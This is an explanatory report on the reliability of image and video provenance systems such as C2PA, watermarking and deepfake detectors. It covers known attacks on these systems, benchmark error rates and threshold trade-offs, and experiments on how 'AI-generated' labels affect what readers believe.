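C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study, but Young and colleagues say it adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and that Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. They say version 2.3 also lets a device obtain a certificate that reflects how secure the device is. The researchers had evidently been sharing their results before the paper came out, and they gave a public talk on the study in February. Version 2.4 followed in April and, in their view, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

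The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts supported the technology in a January 2025 guidance sheet, *CSI Content Credentials*. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the team also calls C2PA promising and most of its recommendations are ordinary engineering, such as making revocation checks compulsory and tying timestamps securely to the content. The evidence shows that nobody should treat a successful check as conclusive, but not that signed provenance is a bad idea.

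### Why signing in the cloud is safer

Fixing the validators would not help if the picture was false before it was signed. A signature protects whatever the signing software received, so an attacker who can give that software an AI image, or make it record something untrue, doesn't need to forge a signature.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft compare a data centre with a user's own device. In a data centre, many layers of security protect the program that writes the manifest and the signing key, and the administrators want the service to work properly. On a personal computer, the administrator is usually the owner, who may be the attacker. Owners can replace or alter any program on the machine, including the one that writes manifests. A security chip can stop them from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program on that machine from using it. The team concludes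 that a conventional offline device can't support high-confidence results. It adds that false manifests from such devices could damage the reputation of manifests signed in the cloud.

The reader's device is also a weak point. Malicious software there could intercept an accurate result from a validator and display a different one.

Young and colleagues were more hopeful about phones, because Android and iOS can tell whether an owner has overridden the phone's built-in protections and can report whether the signing app is running unmodified. But Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, argues that these protections fail on Android. In August he published an AI-generated picture that, he reports, C2PA validation presents as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has C2PA's top assurance level. According to Buchanan, attackers can defeat the phone's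 defences cheaply, and updates can't realistically fix the hardware weaknesses in phones people already own. If he is right, the assurance level records how good the design looked when C2PA assessed it, and readers can learn little from it about what attackers can do now.

In a dedicated camera, the image travels from the sensor to the main processor before the processor signs it, so an attacker could in theory substitute another image on the way. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a sensor chip from ETH Zurich that signs the data at the moment of capture. An attacker would have to tamper with the chip, which would make mass forgery impractical. Manufacturers would need to redesign their sensors, but they can add C2PA to existing cameras with an update. "Foolproof" is also too strong, because even this sensor would sign a photograph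 of a screen.

Cloud signing suits generated images better than photographs. An AI company can create and sign a picture in the same data centre, but a photograph of a collapsed bridge has to be taken by a camera at the scene. Provenance records that identify pictures as AI-made may therefore be stronger than records for real photographs. Young and colleagues accept that online signing is neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations, and want secure offline devices to be widely available. Cloud signing also means trusting a company's administrators instead of a device's owner. Microsoft has a commercial interest in preferring cloud signing because it sells cloud services, but the technical argument holds regardless of who makes it.

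### Sixty combinations

Since manifests, watermarks and fingerprints fail in different ways, Young and colleagues worked out what a validator could conclude if a company used all three. They assumed good conditions, in which the company generates and signs the media in the cloud and keeps databases that link each watermark and fingerprint to the right manifest.

A manifest can be present with a matching hash, present with a hash that doesn't match, or missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results. For instance, the validator may read a watermark that points to a manifest no longer in the database. This gives 75 combinations (3 × 5 × 5), of which the team counts 60 as possible.

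Only 20 of the 60 combinations give high confidence. In some, the file still carries a manifest that passes every check. In the others, the manifest is gone, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file exactly. The remaining 40 give a weaker result or none.

The 20 out of 60 is a count of logical possibilities, though readers could easily mistake it for a success rate. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, for instance, describes the team as having tested how the combinations perform under realistic attacks. Many of the 20 must differ only in details that don't matter, because a valid manifest settles the question whatever the watermark and fingerprint checks return. Young and colleagues point out that the outcomes aren't equally likely, and they expect most files to give no provenance result until C2PA is more common.

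Requiring an exact match rules out many ordinary files. If a messaging app recompresses the bridge photo, a robust watermark may survive and lead back to the original manifest, but the hash will no longer match, just as it wouldn't if someone had added a second wrecked lorry. Young and colleagues would reserve this kind of result, along with fingerprint matches, for forensic investigators. This is sensible, but it leaves the public without an answer about many of the pictures people send one another. The team also expects states and organised criminals to be able to defeat all three methods.

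### How a true label can discredit a real photograph

A reversal attack makes an authenticity service present real media as fake, or fake media as real. In one example from Young and colleagues, the attacker doesn't need to forge anything.

A contractor who wants people to disbelieve the photo of the collapsed bridge could use an AI editing tool to erase a paper cup from the foreground of the real picture. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest correctly stating that AI altered part of the image. When the contractor posts the new version, a platform with a basic validator reads the watermark and labels the photo as AI-generated or modified. The label is accurate, but many people will conclude that the bridge is still standing.

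A fuller display defeats the attack. The validator reads the manifest as well as the watermark, shows a thumbnail of the original photo, and highlights the area that changed. Readers can then see that the bridge had collapsed in the original and that only the cup is missing. This works only if the editing tool records where it made the change, the platform keeps the manifest, and readers look at more than the label. Young and colleagues did not test the display on people. Their example shows that a platform could give readers enough information to recognise the trick, and that showing only a short label would help the contractor.

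An attacker can also try to make an AI image look real by removing its marks and signing it as a camera photo with a stolen certificate. Young and colleagues suggest that a good validator would catch this if someone had reported the theft, but the Nikon case showed that some validators don't act on such reports.

In their other example, an attacker changes the date in a photo's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster looks new. The remedy is for validators to show only signed metadata, which would also have stopped them from showing the false Pixel location.

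### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Many people in the industry recommend using manifests and watermarks together in case one fails. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where both work but contradict each other. In an "Integrity Clash", as the paper calls it, a file has a valid manifest that describes only human editing, while its pixels contain a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated.

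C2PA does not require signers to disclose that a picture came from AI, or to check for an existing watermark before they sign. A valid signature therefore can't show that the manifest is complete.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and processed them in seven ways, producing 3,500 test files. They left one set unmarked and added a 256-bit watermark from Meta's Pixel Seal to the other six. Of those six, one had no manifest, one had a manifest that disclosed the use of AI, and one had a misleading manifest that mentioned only editing. For the last three, the researchers compressed the images, cropped them, or put them through a simulated screenshot before adding the misleading manifest.

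The team counted a watermark as detected when at least 75% of the bits it read from an image matched the bits it had put in. An image with no watermark should match about half the bits by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 percentage points, so 75% is about eight standard deviations above chance. The match averaged 50.2% for unmarked images and 99.9% for watermarked ones. No watermarked image fell below 90%, even after cropping or a simulated screenshot.

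The researchers then submitted the same AI image to the public Verify site with different manifests. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when the manifest was accurate, but presented it as human-edited, without mentioning AI, when the manifest was misleading. Its only warning then was that it didn't recognise the certificate, which the researchers had issued to themselves. They argue that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove that warning, but they didn't test this.

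One proposed solution is to check a file's manifest and watermark together, and flag the file if the manifest is valid but doesn't disclose AI while the watermark does. In the researchers' test, this sorted all 3,500 images correctly. The perfect score isn't very surprising, because the researchers added the watermark themselves, knew what to look for and wrote both kinds of manifest. A platform would have to read watermarks from many companies, most of which keep their decoders closed. A weaker watermark might also disappear during editing, leaving only the misleading manifest.

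The method also has to classify the bridge photo without its paper cup as either "Verified Synthetic" or "Authenticated Fake", neither of which fits, because the editing tool has added a watermark and a manifest. An attacker could also get a genuine signed photo classed as a fake by copying an AI watermark onto it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests a better approach, in which a disagreement between the watermark and the signed history is a reason for a person to investigate.

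### How often does this happen?

None of this research measures how often people use these weaknesses to deceive anyone. Horshack and Buchanan made their forgeries to show that forgery was possible, and then announced them. Nemecek and colleagues produced every image in their tests, and Young and colleagues attach no probabilities to their 60 combinations. One working forgery disproves a claim that forgery is impossible, but a newsroom can't use it to judge whether to expect one false signature in a hundred or one in ten million. The lack of known frauds is also weak evidence that fraud is rare, because a successful forger would keep quiet and a validator that never checks for revocation would not raise an alarm. Estimating the rate would require collecting signed files in circulation and investigating where they came from. The rate may well be low at present, since most genuine pictures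 have no manifest and a forger can post a fake without one.

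## What tests of detectors show

Researchers can count a detector's mistakes much more easily than they can count forged signatures, because they can run the detector on files whose origins they already know and compare its results with those origins.

### Two error rates and a threshold

Researchers test detectors on a labelled test set, a collection of files known to be either synthetic or genuine. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic files that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of genuine files that it leaves alone. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity misses one fake in ten and wrongly flags one genuine file in five. Both figures depend on the threshold, which is the score above which the detector flags a file. If the operator lowers the threshold, sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

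Companies often advertise only a detector's accuracy, the share of test files it classifies correctly. This figure doesn't show the threshold, and it depends heavily on the mix of genuine and fake files. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 100 images, 79 of them fake. A program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate on that set. One open-source detector scored 81% by flagging every fake, but it also flagged 19 of the 21 genuine images. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, scored 71% without recognising a single genuine image.

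The AUC (area under the curve) lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. But a bank still has to choose a threshold before it can act on a score. In the same test, a detector from the company Hive had an AUC of 0.90, so it usually ranked fakes above genuine images. Yet at a score threshold of 0.5, it caught only 24 of the 79 fakes, because the rest scored lower.

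### What the companies report

NVIDIA presented Synthetic Video Detector, a tool for newsrooms, at a graphics conference in July 2026. It scores each frame of a video and averages the scores. According to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Unveils a New AI Tool to Help Newsrooms Detect Synthetic Video*, its accuracy was up to 92% on uncompressed video, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50% compression. The article attributes these figures to NVIDIA's internal testing, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new Synthetic Video Detector can identify fake AI videos* attributes them to a benchmark called AI GVD Bench.

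NVIDIA has published other figures for the same product. NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), a technical summary of the version released in April, gives an accuracy of 85.64% on 4,000 internal videos. The company says the latest revision reaches 94.53%, with an AUC of 0.9614, on an internal test set. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the versions and videos differ, but an editor with a clip from a messaging app can't tell which of them applies. None of them separates missed fakes from false alarms.

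Young and colleagues "speculate" from Microsoft's own analyses that a proprietary detector could be about 95% accurate if the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. They add that images with only a generated patch are harder to detect. They cite research that found off-the-shelf image detectors had precision (the share of flags that are right) below 70% on difficult test sets, and attacks that cut the share of deepfakes some detectors caught to below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, training the detector on adversarial images reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%.

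Scores on academic collections can be far higher. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026) reports 99.92% accuracy for a detector from the company Neural Defend on 660,935 images from WildFake, a research benchmark. The detector wrongly flagged about 7 in 10,000 genuine images. Neural Defend's product also came first among the 36 systems that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, but there it wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 genuine images. Although 21 images is a tiny sample, the gap is much too large to be due to chance. The two tests may have used different versions of the product.

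### Harder tests by outsiders

Deshmukh and colleagues, who list only university affiliations, chose their 100 images to be difficult. Some were real selfies with a different face swapped in, and others were stills from AI video generators or real photos that someone had edited with a Samsung phone's AI tools. On 78 of them, the longer side was no more than 256 pixels. These are some of the results, with a threshold of 0.5 for every system:

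| System | Type | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 85.7% | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 90.5% | 0.890 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 100% | 0.923 |
| Hive | Commercial | 30.4% | 100% | 0.900 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 25.3% | 100% | 0.702 |
| DRCT | Open-source | 35.4% | 90.5% | 0.866 |
| Gemini | General AI model | 51.9% | 95.2% | 0.700 |
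| Claude Opus 4.8 | General AI model | 35.4% | 100% | 0.791 |
| GPT | General AI model | 22.8% | 90.5% | 0.621 |

The typical open-source detector did badly. The median AUC for the 24 of them was 0.566, barely better than guessing.

The ranking is uncertain because each system had one run and the test included only 21 genuine images, which makes the specificity figures very rough. Neural Defend classified 18 of the 21 correctly, which is compatible with a true specificity anywhere between about 65% and 95%. Even a system that classified all 21 correctly might wrongly flag more than one genuine image in ten. The researchers also had to convert each company's output to a common scale. For TruthScan, they applied their own threshold to its score instead of using the service's verdict.

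*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Purdue University study, tested detectors on files that had circulated on social media. It used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of mostly American political deepfakes, and included genuine files that people had accused of being fake. Fact-checkers or news organisations had verified each one. In September 2025, Reality Defender was the most accurate of nine commercial image tools, at 93.5%. Four of the nine scored below 65%, although several companies in the industry claim more than 98%.

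Even the good scores are less impressive given that most of the files were fake. Labelling every file fake would have been about 86% accurate on the images and 82% on the videos. Only four of the nine image tools beat that, and none of the three commercial video tools did. Hive's video tool labelled 66% of the fakes as real. (One sentence in the paper describes this figure as the share of real videos called fake, but the paper's other results show that it is the share of fakes called real.) The best academic detector had an AUC of about 0.75 on images, and one detector from a US government research programme labelled more than 99% of the fake images as real. Lin and colleagues suspect that the government detectors went out of date once their programme ended.

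*SynthForensics* (2026) tested leading detectors on 6,815 videos from five open-source generators that create whole scenes from text. Their AUC fell by an average of 29% from earlier results, and some detectors did worse than chance. In June, *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) reported that current detectors did not generalise to its new collection of deepfakes without retraining.

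*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected files that users of social media and a free detection site had flagged as suspicious during 2024. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on these files, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A detector that starts with a nearly perfect AUC and loses half of it does no better than chance. Some commercial tools have since passed 90% on images in the Purdue test, but that test used different files, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is progress.

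One reason for such falls is that a detector can pass a test by picking up on something other than whether an image is fake. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* notes that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a popular collection of generated images. If all the genuine pictures in a test set are JPEGs and none of the fakes are, a detector that has only learned to recognise JPEG compression will get a perfect score, but it will be useless on a platform that compresses every picture.

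Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS built the MNW benchmark, which is meant to keep up with new generators. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* that a few samples from many generators make a better test than millions from a few. The first version had 250 images from each of 43 generators, 10 videos from each of 27 video systems, and 40,000 audio clips made with 40 methods. Microsoft last updated the collection in spring 2026. MNW provides files for testing detectors but does not rank them. With only 10 videos per system, one extra miss changes a detector's score for that system by ten percentage points. The roughly 50,000 files the team generated are all synthetic, so a tester who wants to measure false positives needs enough genuine files from another source.

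### Asking a chatbot

People also upload pictures to general-purpose chatbots and ask whether they are real. Lin and colleagues tested ten AI models on this task. GPT-5 had the highest AUC, at 0.966 on images and 0.853 on videos, and it caught 82% of the fake images and 63% of the fake videos. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a free model, called everything fake. It was still more accurate on images than GPT-5, at 86%, because 86% of the test images were fake.

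The GPT model that Deshmukh and colleagues tested in 2026 caught only 23% of the fakes. The two tests used different images and different versions, but web search may also help explain the difference in results. Lin and colleagues point out that paid chatbots can look things up online, so they can identify a famous political deepfake by finding a fact-check of it. Deshmukh and colleagues gave every image a neutral file name, and few people are likely to have written about an obscure face swap. If this explanation is right, chatbots are most useful for fakes that somebody has already exposed, and much less useful in the first hour after a video appears.

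### Compression, language and skin tone

A detector's error rate can be much higher for some people's files than its average suggests. The best evidence concerns recording quality. If NVIDIA's figures apply equally to genuine and synthetic clips, its detector wrongly flags 8% of genuine videos when they are uncompressed and 18% when they are heavily compressed. A witness who sends genuine footage through a messaging app would then be more than twice as likely as a broadcaster who uploads the original file to have it flagged. The leading detectors in the *SynthForensics* test lost more than 30 points under heavy compression.

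Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that compressing, blurring, rotating or recolouring their files changed most detectors' AUC by less than 10%. They suggest that social media platforms had already compressed these files, so compressing them again did little extra harm. This explanation is consistent with the other tests, but the small changes aren't reassuring, because several of these detectors were already doing badly.

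WITNESS wrote in October 2026 that detectors with good laboratory results break down on files that people have compressed, shared and sent over slow connections, which are often the files that matter most. Its own benchmark, *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), is a framework for judging whether a tool is useful to the people who need it. *TRIED* asks whether users can access the tool and understand its result, and whether the tool treats people fairly and suits the local context. A newsroom could use these questions to reject a tool with excellent scores that returned, for instance, a percentage with no explanation.

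There is less evidence on language. Young and colleagues say fake audio is known to be hard to detect because voices vary so much in language, accent and age, and recordings vary in quality. In MNW, Roca and colleagues include real cases from journalists and human-rights groups. They mark some of these cases "inconsistent" because experts could not reach a conclusion, and language gaps were one of the causes. But the scripts for MNW's 40,000 synthetic audio clips come from an English-language collection, so the clips can't be used to test whether a detector works in Hausa or Tagalog.

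There is even less evidence on skin tone. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors that academics had designed to treat demographic groups more equally, but their score tables give only overall results, as do those of Deshmukh and colleagues, so neither set of scores shows whether the detectors treat people equally. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need more than 400 genuine files from each of two groups to distinguish reliably between a 5% false positive rate for one and a 10% rate for the other. Deshmukh and colleagues had 21 genuine files in total.

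### How many flags are right

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong, as an earlier example showed. NVIDIA's accuracy figures allow a more realistic version. If a detector has 92% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and 200 of the 10,000 clips a newsroom receives are synthetic, the detector flags 184 of the fakes. It also flags 784 of the 9,800 genuine clips, or 8%. Only 184 of the 968 flags, or 19%, are correct.

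| Sensitivity and specificity | Synthetic clips in 10,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 200 | 184 | 784 | 19% |
| 82% | 200 | 164 | 1,764 | 8.5% |
| 92% | 5,000 | 4,600 | 400 | 92% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. For the first detector, that is 92 divided by 8, or 11.5. The odds before the check were 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49, so after a flag they are 11.5 to 49. A detector with 92% sensitivity would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of genuine clips for half of its flags to be right.

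A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of flags that are correct from 19% to 73%, but only if the two made mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't, because heavy compression can confuse both.

The clips that the detector doesn't flag are much less likely to be fake, with only 16 fakes among 9,032. This is due more to the rarity of fakes than to the detector, because 98% of all the clips, flagged or not, are genuine.

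### Moving the threshold

In *Advanced Usage*, a guide for customers, NVIDIA is unusually open about how its detector's threshold affects accuracy on synthetic and real videos. At the default threshold of 0.3, the detector correctly identifies 96% of synthetic videos and 70% of real ones. At 0.5, it correctly identifies 85% of synthetic videos and 82% of real ones. A customer who saw only the average of the two figures, 83% at 0.3 and 83.5% at 0.5, would think the choice of threshold made little difference.

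In the newsroom with 200 fakes among 10,000 clips, the choice of threshold makes a large difference. The default threshold misses 8 fakes and wrongly flags 2,940 genuine clips, while a threshold of 0.5 misses 30 fakes and wrongly flags 1,764 genuine clips. The default, which is lower, catches 22 more fakes but raises 1,176 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a fake is more than 53 times as bad as wrongly flagging a genuine clip. If half the clips were synthetic, that ratio would be close to one to one.

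The right ratio of false positives to false negatives depends on how much harm a fake would do, how much harm holding back a true report would do, and who suffers in each case, so nobody can calculate it from the video. NVIDIA describes its detector as "intentionally biased toward false positives over false negatives to prioritize safety". This is a reasonable default for a broadcaster that can check each flagged clip before using it, but it isn't obviously the safe option for a protester whose genuine video a platform blocks automatically.

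Deshmukh and colleagues found that other detectors made the opposite error. At a threshold of 0.5, TruthScan, Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the genuine images but missed at least 64% of the fakes. A platform that replaced one of these with NVIDIA's detector and kept the default setting could change its policy on suspicious media without anyone deciding to.

Whoever runs the service usually sets the detector's threshold. NVIDIA lets its customers change it, but the people who filmed the clips have no say, and an operator could change it without telling them. Lin and colleagues doubt that most users could set the threshold well even if allowed to, because doing so requires many files whose true origin the user already knows. The best setting also changes as new generators appear.

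There is also a security argument for telling outsiders less. The repeated-editing attack on watermark decoders works on detectors too, and exact scores make it easier. Young and colleagues therefore suggest giving access only to trusted partners, limiting how many files they can submit, and returning a verdict without a score. This would make attacks harder, but partners could not see whether a photo had narrowly crossed the threshold or scored close to 1, so they would have to use the operator's threshold.

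### When a good detector is wrong

Young and colleagues argue that people trust a detector more the better it performs, so the mistakes of the best detectors are likely to do the most damage. They worry especially about missed fakes. An editor will ignore a detector that is wrong a third of the time when it passes a dubious video, but after seeing a detector judge 200 videos correctly, the same editor may broadcast the next one it passes without further checks.

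This is plausible, but Young and colleagues don't measure it, and it doesn't follow that better detectors do more harm overall. Cutting a detector's misses from 10% to 1% reduces total harm unless each remaining miss does at least ten times as much damage as before. That could happen if people stopped making other checks, or if most newsrooms bought the same detector and so made the same mistake on the same day.

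Defenders of detectors reply that nobody should treat a score as a verdict. NVIDIA tells newsrooms to use its scores to decide which clips need a closer look, according to International Business Times Australia. If a detector used for this kind of triage had 92% sensitivity and specificity, a newsroom's staff could review 968 clips instead of 10,000 and still see 184 of the 200 fakes. Although 81% of the flags would be wrong, that matters much less if a competent person checks each one before anybody acts on it.

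Triage handles false positives better than false negatives, because nobody reviews the 16 fakes that the detector passed. This is a good reason to set a low threshold. But at NVIDIA's default setting, staff would have to review 3,132 clips, which might be too many for a small newsroom. Delay can also do harm, since a real video of an attack may be much less useful to the public a day later. Reviewers also need a way to judge clips better than the detector does, such as finding the person who filmed the clip or matching the scene to a map.

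The test results reported by Deshmukh and colleagues don't support their claim that a user could plausibly trust Neural Defend and Reality Defender without human review. At Neural Defend's error rates in that test, a newsroom that checked 10,000 files, 200 of them fake, would get about 1,600 flags, and about 1,400 of those would be on authentic files.

### New generators and real traffic

A detector's score on last year's generators is only weak evidence of how it will perform on one released next week, and results from *SynthForensics* and the DeepSpeak dataset suggest that scores can fall steeply. A test set also becomes less reliable once it is published, because companies can train their detectors on its files. Roca and colleagues forbid this for MNW but admit that they can't prevent it, so they advise anyone buying a commercial detector not to rely on MNW to choose one.

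*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) distinguishes two gaps between a benchmark and the claims that companies build on it. The score may not carry over to the files a customer receives, and knowing that a file is synthetic may not be enough to prevent deception. Even a perfect benchmark would not settle the second issue. In the Arup fraud, a detector might have flagged the fake video call, but it would have had nothing to detect in the phishing email or the instant messages. A harmless AI avatar in a company meeting, on the other hand, would set off an alarm even though nobody was being deceived.

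A platform could learn more from its own traffic than from any public benchmark. It would need to pick files at random, including ones its detector had passed, and ask specialists to trace where each one came from. This is slow and expensive, and the results would still be rough. If 2% of the traffic is synthetic, a sample of 1,000 files would contain about 20 fakes. A detector that caught 18 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The specialists would also fail to reach a conclusion on some files. If the platform left those out, its detector would probably look better than it was, because poor quality and heavy compression make files hard for both people and software to judge.

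## What experiments show about labels, verdicts and belief

To test whether a detector's score or a signed record changes what people believe, researchers show people the same posts with and without a label and compare their answers. Labels change some minds, but usually not many, and often in unintended ways.

### Records that reassure and records that alarm

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) is the main experiment on C2PA-style records. Two of the five authors worked at Adobe and one at the BBC, both of which help run C2PA. The researchers showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it, such as that a photo showed a meteor falling into a volcano. They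 then rated the same feed again with an icon on each post that opened a panel listing who had signed the file and what edits they had made.

The records worked well on composites, which combine two or more pictures. Participants could see the originals in the panel, and their agreement with the false claims fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points.

They worked less well when the picture was real and the claim was false. The meteor photo, for example, was authentic, but the meteor probably landed about 10 km from the volcano. Agreement with the claims about uncomposited lifestyle pictures rose by 0.21 points on average, yet participants got no closer to the truth. Agreement must therefore have risen for false claims as well as true ones, so a clean record seems to have made some false captions more believable.

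About half the participants saw only intact records. The rest saw a feed where some records were marked "incomplete" or "invalid", and nobody told them what these words meant. Agreement with the claims changed as follows:

| Record shown | Posts with true claims | Posts with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed with only intact records | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Intact, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
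| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The worst result was for true claims with an invalid record, which lost 1.24 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Genuine files do fail their checks, as Arizona's signed image did. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. They tested 18 versions of the icon and its wording and found no evidence that any worked better than the others.

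No group rated the feed twice without records, so some of the change could come from participants reconsidering their ratings or guessing what the researchers wanted. This can't explain much of the drop for invalid records, because ratings of true claims with intact records hardly changed. A comparison between the two feeds also suggests that the records affected trust. People who saw one accurate news article marked "incomplete" lowered their trust in it by 0.48 points more than people who saw it with an intact record.

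The study is now three years old, and how to display C2PA records is still unsettled. Young and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no guidance existed on how a certificate's security level should affect what viewers see. They expect confusion if one tool displays a weakly secured record and another hides it.

### What "AI-generated" does to a true story

Labels that mark a file as AI-generated are simpler than provenance panels, and researchers have tested them more often. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, even when the headline was true or written by a human. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, people were as sceptical of wrongly labelled human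 headlines as of AI ones.

Labelling a headline "AI-generated" had about a third as large an effect as labelling it "false", blue News reports. Participants didn't think "AI-generated" meant "false", but they assumed that AI had written the whole article unsupervised. A newspaper that used AI only to tidy up a headline might therefore lose more trust than it deserved.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a larger single experiment, supports the basic result. A nationally representative sample of 3,861 people read a news article about a proposed policy. Those who saw an AI label thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but the label had no significant effect on whether they supported it. The penalty was smaller among people the researchers had first reminded that AI can write text. Whether the article argued for one side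 or gave both made no significant difference.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that AI-written arguments about public policies were equally persuasive to 1,601 Americans whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average and that most participants believed the labels.

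These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies tested different things. Readers can judge an argument about paying student athletes without caring who wrote it. With a news report, they have to trust that somebody checked the facts, so it makes sense that an AI label hurts its credibility more.

Other conflicting findings are harder to explain. A study of more than 400 people, described by The Debrief, found that an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. The science topic may have contributed, since readers might expect a machine to be good at technical material, but this is a guess. Another experiment on text found that AI labels had no significant effect on accuracy, credibility or sharing.

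Studies of images are more relevant to authenticity services than studies of headlines. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that focus on harm. Labels generally reduced belief in the posts. But every image in the study was both AI-generated and misleading, so the study could not show whether labels also reduce belief in true posts.

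*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested how labels on AI images affect belief in the claims posted with them. The 1,354 participants, half in the US and half in the EU, each saw 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI image. One false post claimed that migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, and one true post said that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI image. For a third group, one in three images was wrongly labeled or wrongly left unlabeled. Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

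Labeling the AI image helped participants slightly. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

The labels also made some judgements worse. The study's regression coefficients imply that, compared with the control group, people who saw labels had about a fifth lower odds of accepting a true claim with an AI image and about a seventh lower odds of rejecting a false claim with a human-made image. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On the AUC scale used for detectors, where 0.5 is guessing, their performance works out at roughly 0.61, against 0.63 for people who saw no labels. This difference is only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

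One limitation of the result for true claims is that the researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also note that few news agencies illustrate stories with realistic AI pictures, so labels probably do little harm to true news for now. The harm would grow if many genuine photos carried an AI label because someone had used an AI tool for a small edit, such as removing a paper cup.

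### Posts without a label

The result for false claims with human-made images is the most awkward, because these posts carried no label in the correctly labelled group. One explanation is the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues described in 2020. When a platform puts warnings on some false stories, readers may assume that the stories without warnings have passed a check. People in this experiment may have treated an AI label as such a warning, and its absence as approval. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that labels might draw attention towards AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photo with a false caption.

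Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labelled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think the results may differ because images work differently from text. Their instructions could matter too, since they told participants in the label groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated, which would encourage people to read something into a missing label. None of these studies varied only the medium or only the instructions, so the disagreement is unresolved.

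The effect of a label can also depend on what people believe about the other items they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and told some participants that AI had written them. Being told this lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

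The experiment by Feng and colleagues can't show whether people will distrust unsigned photos once signed ones are common, because every post in their second feed had a record of some kind. It does show a small contrast effect, in which posts with intact records scored 0.08 points higher for trust and 0.09 points higher for accuracy when other posts in the feed had faulty records. The drop in trust for the "incomplete" news article suggests that people might well penalise a missing record too. But an explicit "incomplete" mark is more alarming than no icon, so the size of the penalty is unknown.

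### When the verdict is wrong

Participants in the mislabelled group of the image experiment kept relying on labels. They were worse than the correctly labelled group at rejecting false claims with AI images, as one would expect if some of them found a missing label reassuring. They were also better at accepting true claims with AI images, because some of those images were missing a label they should have had.

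The evidence is weaker for the opposite mistake, where a service labels a genuine photo AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no significant difference between the two label groups for human-made images. The difference was in the direction their theory predicted, but each participant saw only four wrongly labelled photos, two with true claims and two with false ones, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

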